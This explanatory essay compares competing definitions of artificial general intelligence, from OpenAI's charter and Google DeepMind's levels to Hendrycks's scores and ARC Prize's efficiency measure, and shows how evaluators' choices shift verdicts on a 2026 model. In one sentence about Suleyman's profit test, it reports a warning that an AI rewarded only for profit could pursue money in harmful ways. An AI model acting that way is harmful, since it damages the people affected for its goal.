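# Unclear criteria for artificial general intelligence and the incentives to claim or deny it

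## What is artificial general intelligence, and what does it mean to recognise it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad abilities at about human level or above. Several large AI companies say their goal is to build one. Researchers disagree about which abilities count, how well a system must perform, and which people to compare it with, and the field has no accepted test for AGI.

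In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. ARC Prize, a foundation whose test Brockman had cited, saw real progress but declined to call it AGI. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AGI was "sort of" here with the models then available.

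All of these people follow the field closely, and all but Altman were judging the same product. They disagree partly about facts, since Walsh expects failures that Huang presumably does not. But much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew exactly what Astra can do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. Without one, nobody can check their claim just by examining the model more carefully.

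### Where the term comes from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland. The paper warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could make military confrontation unstable. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that now requires a human mind. His criterion was whether a machine could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes his sentence without the words "industrial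 or military", which makes it read much more like a definition of intelligence in general.

Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for ideas and getting "artificial general intelligence" from Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him. Goertzel did not love the term, but he liked "strong AI" less. "Strong AI" implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed unfair to a chess machine as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine behaving as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also alluded to the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

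Accounts differ slightly on who suggested the name and when. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date his suggestion to 2001, while Peter Voss, in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), credits Goertzel, Legg and himself jointly in 2002. None of the three knew of Gubrud. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on the Astra dispute, Gubrud said in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the phrase eight years earlier.

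This group used the term to rally people around the goal of building thinking machines. Most AI research had turned to programs that did one job each, and anyone who talked of that goal risked being taken for "a nutcase", as Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The book described AGI as having a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control and as solving "a variety of complex problems". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count, though a rallying term and book title hardly needed such precision. Goertzel himself granted that no real system is ever totally general and that "intelligence" is a poorly defined word.

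The term's meaning began to matter once companies adopted it. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan, Kahn reports. OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015, and its 2018 charter defined the term economically, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Investors followed, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) records a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in April 2025, led by the Japanese group SoftBank. By that October, Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) described the once-fringe idea as a rallying cry for the leading laboratories, in an industry that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars in three years. There was still no more agreement about what the term meant than when the book's editors used it.

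### Breadth, level, and two things AGI is not

Some of the confusion goes away if we separate a system's generality, or how many things it can do, from its performance, or how well it does them. Musser gives two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for everything else. An early large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, was barely articulate, but a user could ask it for almost anything.

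*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an influential classification from Google DeepMind, turned this distinction into a grid of performance and generality. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025), meaning how the system compares with people on a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

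The second definition depends on the first. Suppose a system matches an ordinary adult on 80 tasks out of 100 but an expert on only 30. The same system looks broad compared with the adult and narrow compared with the expert. So anyone who calls a system general has already chosen a standard of comparison, usually without mentioning it.

On Morris and colleagues' grid, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as a "virtuoso" narrow system, while the chatbots of about 2024 were only "emerging" AGI, the lowest general rank. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out this classification in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, but they object that it treats systems as either narrow or general, a criticism that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises. They propose five degrees of generality instead. This seems right, because a program that handles all office software is more general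 than AlphaGo but less general than a person, and a two-way label doesn't show where it falls between them.

AGI is also different from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Kahn describes as AI smarter than all humans combined. The people who popularised "AGI" expected machines to pass through human level on the way to something greater. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. People often conflate AGI and ASI in public discussion, and this alone can lead them to opposite verdicts on the same system. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes the two and thinks AGI arrived with the first capable language models. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that these models qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Someone who takes "AGI" to mean "cleverer than all of us" will find that claim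 absurd, but may not disagree with Agüera y Arcas about the models themselves.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, dissents without making that mix-up. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet to learn. His concern is how a system acquired its abilities, whereas Agüera y Arcas asks what it can do with them.

Consciousness is a separate matter again. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems need not be "conscious", so long as they could do the work. Morris and colleagues adopted a similar principle, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* sums up as a focus on capabilities rather than processes. Under that principle a system could qualify as AGI and have no experiences whatever. A conscious system could equally fail to qualify, as a mouse would. (The definition in Goertzel's book is a partial exception,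 since "self-understanding" at least leans towards the inner life.)

### What exactly is under test

A claim such as "Astra is AGI" also needs to specify whether "Astra" means the language model alone or the model together with the software around it. The model alone only takes in text or other data and produces more. Developers add software that passes it instructions, stores notes, and lets it run programs or click through web pages. A model that pursues a goal over many steps in this way is called an agent. When researchers test an agent, they call this software the harness, and it determines what information the model receives, what notes it can keep and which tools it can use.

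The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts an agent in small, unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the agent must work out the goal and the rules. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

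The same model's two results, both real, differ by 37 points. In the Chinese essay *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) interprets the lower figure as closer to the ability of the model alone and the higher one as the ability of a whole system that engineers have tuned.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may be hard to separate, and people will not use a stripped-down model anyway. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's credited intelligence depend on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Their choice makes sense for predicting what a product will do in an office. However, a verdict of "AGI" then applies to a particular combination of model and software, and people who do not specify the combination can misunderstand each other even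 when their numbers are accurate.

### Having, recognising and declaring an ability

Even when the subject and the definition are fixed, "AGI has arrived" can refer to any of three events. A system may have acquired an ability. Someone may have recognised the ability, meaning they judged that the system has it. Or someone may have declared it, meaning they formally stated that a criterion has been met, with consequences under a contract, policy or law. These events often happen separately, although people tend to assume they happen together.

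An AI system can have an ability that almost nobody knows about. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) expect a new capability to exist first inside the company that developed it. A possible example came in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, as relayed by AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Outsiders evaluating Astra had no access to the stronger model. Testers can also miss an ability in a model they do have. Someone who ran ARC-AGI-3 only in the standard harness would have had little reason to suspect that a score near 100% was possible.

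People can also credit a machine with an ability it lacks. Eliza, a chatbot built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules and falling back on lines like "Tell me more". Some users believed that it understood them. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman officially passed a live competition based on the Turing test, in which a judge reads a text conversation and tries to tell the machine from the person. Kahn points out that both programs lacked most human cognitive skills. The judges had recognised something closer to skill at evasion than to general intelligence.

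When speaking about Astra, Brockman said he personally thought AGI was here, but he did not formally declare it. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual idea. Bauschard (2026) made the same distinction a day after the launch in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, arguing that naming an era is a claim about history, which differs from testing a model for AGI and reporting that it passed.

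A declaration of AGI needs only a written criterion and someone with the authority to apply it. If the criterion is poor, a declaration can satisfy it and still be wrong about the system. Kahn reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once used a test of $100 billion in profits. Under a test like that, a very profitable narrow product could qualify as AGI, while a general system that lost money could not.

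Sarma and colleagues caution against waiting for economic effects before recognising AGI. They distinguish between a capability existing, being widely used, and affecting society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to rise. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay may be far shorter for AI. Still, a stable labour market is weak evidence that a capability does not exist.

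In AI safety, most declarations concern capability thresholds, which are narrower than AGI. A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers set safeguards or duties once a system has it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies that use such thresholds. Sarma and colleagues explain that a system could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion well before it was general by anyone's definition. A threshold for cyberattacks can therefore be set without agreeing on what "general" means. Developers still have to recognise when a model has reached it, because if their tests miss the ability, the extra safeguards are not applied.

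Recognising AGI therefore affects practical decisions. Investors fund companies partly based on how close they believe AGI is, developers choose safeguards based on what they think a model can do, and governments base policies on similar judgements. Sarma and colleagues note that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

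## What do the leading definitions measure?

The leading definitions of AGI measure different things. OpenAI's definition is based on paid work. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare systems with people across many tasks, while another group uses the kind of tests that psychologists give to humans. The creator of the ARC-AGI benchmarks puts more weight on how efficiently a system learns than on what it can already do. Some researchers think that even humans do not have general intelligence, so the field should aim for something else.

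### Paid work

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means systems that are "highly autonomous" and that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 interprets this to mean that the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and run largely on its own. The system does not need consciousness, emotions or a human way of thinking.

An evaluator can apply this definition without a theory of intelligence. Morris and colleagues consider it a strength that the inner mechanism doesn't matter, and they note that economic value could serve as a measure. Governments already collect figures on wages and hours for many occupations. The definition also bears on what many people most want to know about AI, which is whether it could do their job.

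A promise in the charter also depends on the definition. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply this, someone would have to forecast when a system will outperform humans at most valuable work, and the wording leaves much of that forecast to judgment.

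The word "most" in OpenAI's charter could refer to hours or wages. If AI outperformed people at every desk job but no other job, and desk jobs made up 40% of working hours but 60% of wages, then AI would outperform humans at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. "Humans" could mean the average worker in a job or the best one. It is also unclear whether "work" includes physical jobs such as cooking, nursing and building. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but the charter does not exclude it.

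Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that nobody could carry out the assessment, because an evaluator would have to test systems on an ever-growing set of tasks. The problem is probably worse, because AI itself changes which work is valuable. When machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price falls and people move on to other work. A system could therefore outperform people at most of the work that had value in 2018 but not at most of the work that has value now. An evaluator could avoid this problem by using a list of occupations fixed at some date, but the charter does not provide one.

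Economic value also may not track intelligence. Morris and colleagues note that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, though they grant that such abilities could create value indirectly, for instance if a creative system wrote books that sold well. They also worry that a system has to be in use before it creates any value, so laws or ethical objections could keep a capable system from qualifying. This objection is much weaker if we read "outperform" as describing an ability, which the charter's wording allows.

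OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or work. A chatbot that answers hard questions better than most people, but cannot finish a job without supervision, might meet this description but not the charter's. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Altman published that year deal less with a future AGI and more with the present.

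### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues based their grid of performance and generality on six principles, which they drew from a comparison of nine earlier definitions, including OpenAI's. They argue that a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, and should require both breadth and skill. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. Being able to do a task should be enough, even if nobody has deployed the system to do it. Evaluators should choose tasks that people value in real life. Finally, a definition should set out stages of progress rather than a single endpoint.

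The stages are levels of performance, which the researchers illustrated with the systems of 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
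| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (at first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Evaluators compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard much higher than it may look. A system at the 50th percentile for translating Finnish has to match a typical person who can translate Finnish.

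A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results cannot raise it. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 were already competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which put them at level 1 ("emerging") overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports this mixed result, stating that Morris and colleagues placed such systems at "competent" narrow AI and at no level of AGI. Their grid lists ChatGPT under "Emerging AGI".

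Levels let people with different definitions say where they differ. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived by 2023 at level 1, and they think OpenAI's charter fits level 4. Many older definitions fit level 2. Two people who argue over whether a system is AGI may therefore agree about its level and disagree only about which level counts as AGI. The placement of OpenAI's definition is debatable, though, because the charter gives no percentile. "Outperform humans" could reasonably mean outperforming the typical worker, which is closer to level 2.

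Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. At level 0, a person does everything without AI. At the next five levels, AI serves as a tool, a consultant that takes on a substantial role when asked, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and an agent that acts fully on its own. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. OpenAI's charter instead makes "highly autonomous" part of the definition of AGI. A system that gives expert answers on almost any subject but acts only on request could be an Expert AGI working as a consultant on Morris and colleagues' scales, but it would not meet the charter's definition.

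Morris and colleagues do not provide a test. They leave open which tasks count, how many a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since we call people generally intelligent even though they are better at some tasks than others. They also want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, because no list could cover everything a general intelligence can do.

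For now, the grid is easier to use for rejecting a claim than for confirming one. A critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately to show that it is not AGI at a given level. Confirming that a system qualifies requires an agreed collection of tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these may disqualify a system, but passing all five might not be enough.

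### A profile of ten faculties

The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, goes some way towards supplying the missing test. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

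The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

To evaluate a system, researchers first give it many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent third party checks the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. A system that outscores 620 out of 1,000 people on memory is at the 62nd percentile for memory.

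The result is a profile with ten entries. Burnell and colleagues do not combine them into one number or name a point at which a system becomes AGI, but they do describe some possible profiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real-world work. One above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on every faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

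The people in the sample differ from those in the earlier grid. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative group of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. Most such adults cannot translate Finnish at all, so the group's 50th percentile would be a very low bar for that task. The sample is still sensible because they want to measure abilities that nearly all adults have, such as attention and reasoning, rather than trained skills like translating Finnish.

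Testers cannot yet apply the whole framework. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, and they are working with academic researchers on private ones. They acknowledge that nobody has established how much a weakness in one faculty matters in practice. A system that cannot plan will presumably do badly on long projects, but this still needs evidence. They insist that companies test a product on the actual work it will do before deploying it.

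Tools make the measurements harder to interpret. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues require, at minimum, that human participants get the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory, since the system and the participants may look up the answer.

### Scores from intelligence research

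*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the most specific threshold. It defines AGI as a system that at least equals a "well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method, to find out which results were correlated. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and each of these into narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze.

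Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad domains worth 10 points each. Their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were as follows:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
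| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The two kinds of long-term memory, storage and retrieval, are easy to confuse. To test storage, a tester might ask about the main conflict in a film the system watched last weekend. Both models scored zero on storage. Retrieval tests cover what a system already knows, including whether it invents facts. One question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one.

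GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but at least ten of those points came from vision and hearing. GPT-4 could not process images or sound in these tests, so part of the increase reflects new types of input rather than better reasoning. The seven-point gain in reasoning is stronger evidence that reasoning improved.

Both scores are now old, and the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition doesn't give scores for any other models. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. That year has passed, but nobody can check the forecast from their published results.

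This approach is attractive mainly because it borrows tests whose makers have spent decades working out what they measure in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, rates it highly for this and for specifying which people it compares machines with. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately avoid the problems of economic measures, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. That is a good objection to a profit test like the one once in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but a weak one to the definition in OpenAI's charter, since no phone outperforms people at most work.

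However, a test can measure one thing in people and another in machines. A person who solves an unfamiliar puzzle is probably reasoning, but a model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles during training. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychological tests might lack construct validity for computers, meaning that they might not measure what they are supposed to. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones to catch models that have merely learned the test. Their definition also lists kinds of tasks instead of fixed questions, so evaluators can switch to better tests as they appear. But without fixed questions, two graders may give the same model different scores.

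Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten domains the same weight to reward breadth, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Some of the resulting point values look odd, with calculus worth two points and drawing circles quickly with a mouse worth one. They also warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the same problem by averaging the domain scores differently.

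A deeper disagreement concerns workarounds. Today's models can take in very long texts, so a developer can make up for missing long-term memory by feeding in a record of past events. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it hides the weakness without removing it. Anyone who judges a system only by what it accomplishes might ask why this matters if the system can recall last week's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the workaround is expensive, strains the model's attention and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the weakness should eventually show up in what the system can do, and both sides could agree on the verdict. But this answer is based on the technology of 2025, and it will become weaker if external memory keeps improving.

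*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not require a system to act on its own, but never state whether answering well when prompted is enough. OpenAI's charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous", which rules out a system that only responds to prompts.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks all such lists of skills measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes into account the system's priors, meaning what it knows about a task before it starts; its experience, or how much relevant new information it receives; and generalisation difficulty, which is roughly how far the new task departs from what the system has met before.

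Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds of practice and the other after ten thousand. A test of skill would score them equally, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. He treats skill as a product of intelligence that a developer can also obtain by other means. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill for a system that generalises poorly. High scores then reflect the developer's data and effort, and are little guide to how the system would cope with something new.

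ARC Prize rejects the economic definition of AGI, which it considers a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. It defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) defines AGI more fully as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

To measure this, the designers try to give people and machines an equal start. Their puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", the basic concepts that people are born with or learn very early, and leave out language and cultural knowledge. They also choose tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, they measure experience by counting actions. They tested about 500 members of the public and, for each game level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system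 that needs more actions than the median has learned less efficiently than this group.

"Efficiently" could also refer to other resources, such as money, electricity or training data, and the choice could change the result. A model might solve a new game in fewer moves than a person after training on far more data. Chollet's definition accounts for that earlier learning under priors, but a count of moves does not. Restricting the puzzles to core knowledge reduces the advantage of broad training but may not remove it.

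*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's similarly titled work, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to that one quality. The doubt seems reasonable, since we would normally call an experienced doctor's judgement intelligent even if she now learns more slowly than her students. An employer choosing an AI system may also care more about what it can already do than about how little practice it needed.

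Chollet replies that the word "general" supports him. According to The Decoder, he argues that general intelligence means facing any new task and solving it independently, not being trained for a wide range of tasks. He identifies something that long lists of skills miss, since no list can contain tasks that nobody has thought of yet, but this doesn't show that existing skills are irrelevant. Other researchers include both. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as one of several prerequisites for generality, and Burnell and colleagues make learning one of their ten faculties.

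No single benchmark could establish that a system meets ARC Prize's definition, because "any skill a human can" covers far more than puzzles. Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize said Astra had surpassed human efficiency by this measure but declined to call it AGI. The foundation said the games, unlike the real world, are tightly bounded, with closed-ended rules and goals.

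### The case against generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, accept Chollet's emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". They argue that people seem general only because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking and planning, but left them poor at much else. We call Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, but he is weak next to an ordinary chess program, which is not particularly difficult to write.

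They want any definition of the field's goal to pass three tests: the goal must be achievable, it must be consistent with the definition's own wording, and researchers must be able to measure progress towards it. They conclude that every existing definition fails at least one. They think Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general when those abilities are not. They consider Morris and colleagues' unachievable, because finite resources cannot produce high performance on everything, and the one in OpenAI's charter impossible to assess.

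"Superhuman adaptable intelligence" is a proposed replacement for the concept of artificial general intelligence. A system with it could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Its proponents would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They consider the idea closest to Chollet's, but object to his using human intelligence as the benchmark, since a system can surpass people without imitating them. They also expect the best systems to be specialists, with different AIs for predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

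Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

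That response is correct but doesn't weaken the usual definitions much. OpenAI, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues all compare machines with people on human tasks, and people already show that one finite system can do many of these tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. But human tasks are a small and related subset of those problems, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure.

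They also accept that a broad system might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. Anyone who judges systems by what they can do would call such a system general, so the dispute is partly about engineering and partly about what "general" means. Their engineering advice may still be right, since concentrating on one problem produced AlphaFold, the protein-folding program.

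Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal has some of the weaknesses they find in others. Exceeding humans at "any" task is a stricter demand than exceeding them at "most" work. An evaluator still has to choose the tasks used to measure the speed of adaptation. The definition includes tasks outside human ability only if they have "utility", a term the researchers deliberately leave undefined.

### Other names

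Some people avoid the argument by using a different term. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI" and, 吴 writes, ties the term closely to risk. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that can carry out complex, many-step tasks in the real world. He suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like the focus on realistic tasks but warn that rewarding an AI only for profit could lead it to pursue money in harmful ways.

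Others split "AGI" into grades. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, distinguishes weak, partial and full versions. Weak AGI performs tasks at an average human level. Partial AGI performs most tasks at expert level but has limited autonomy. Full AGI can do roughly all human intellectual work on its own, at expert level or beyond. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* collects definitions of AGI, including a similarly strict one that requires an AI to surpass the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

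Hendrycks and colleagues keep the term "AGI" but also list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a dangerous new pathogen, "recursive AI" could do all of AI research without human help, and "replacement AI" could do almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. These names are more practical than "powerful AI" because each describes a specific ability or effect. A government worried about pandemics can ask whether a system could create a pathogen without first deciding how intelligent the system is.

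### The criteria side by side

| Author | Unit | Reference class | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (charter) | Economically valuable work | "Humans", not specified further | Outperforms them at most such work, with high autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues | Cognitive tasks | Adults with the relevant skill | Levels; "Competent AGI" reaches the 50th percentile on most tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | Representative adults with upper secondary education | None; a profile of percentiles |
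| Hendrycks and colleagues | Points in ten domains | A well-educated adult | 100% |
| ARC Prize, after Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | Humans; in ARC-AGI-3, the median person who completed the level | Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently |
| Goldfeder and colleagues (in place of AGI) | Speed of adapting to new tasks | Humans, for the tasks humans can do | Can learn to exceed them at any such task, and can learn useful tasks beyond them |

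## Why can one system meet one definition and fail another?

The definitions above measure different things, so a system can meet one and fail another. But two evaluators who use the same definition can also disagree, because every definition leaves some decisions to them. They must decide whom to compare the system with, which tasks to set, how often it may fail, what it may use, what counts as one system, and whether ability is enough without any effect on the economy. They also need a rule for combining strong and weak results into a single answer.

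### What the evaluator has to decide

"Human level" can refer to several groups of people. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones lists the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in a field and the entire human population, each of which sets a different threshold. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No person comes close to this, since nobody is an excellent accountant, translator, programmer and tax lawyer at once. A system would have to be far more capable than any human to meet that standard, but it could fail at most professions and still count as human-level if we compared it with one person.

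The choice of tasks can also change the verdict. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and a system succeeds at 95% of text-only tasks and 40% of tasks with images. It scores 89.5% and passes if nine-tenths of the test is text-only, but scores 67.5% and fails if the test is split evenly between the two. Someone who picks the tasks after seeing what the system does well can get almost any result, so Aguilera Briones marks down definitions that let the person making the claim choose the tasks.

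Few definitions state how reliable a system must be, so "can do the task" might mean succeeding half the time or almost always. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026 at a success rate of 80%. Whether 80% is good enough depends on the work. If a job has ten steps and a system gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 11% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. These figures assume that errors are independent and nobody fixes them, so they exaggerate the problem for agents that can check their own work.

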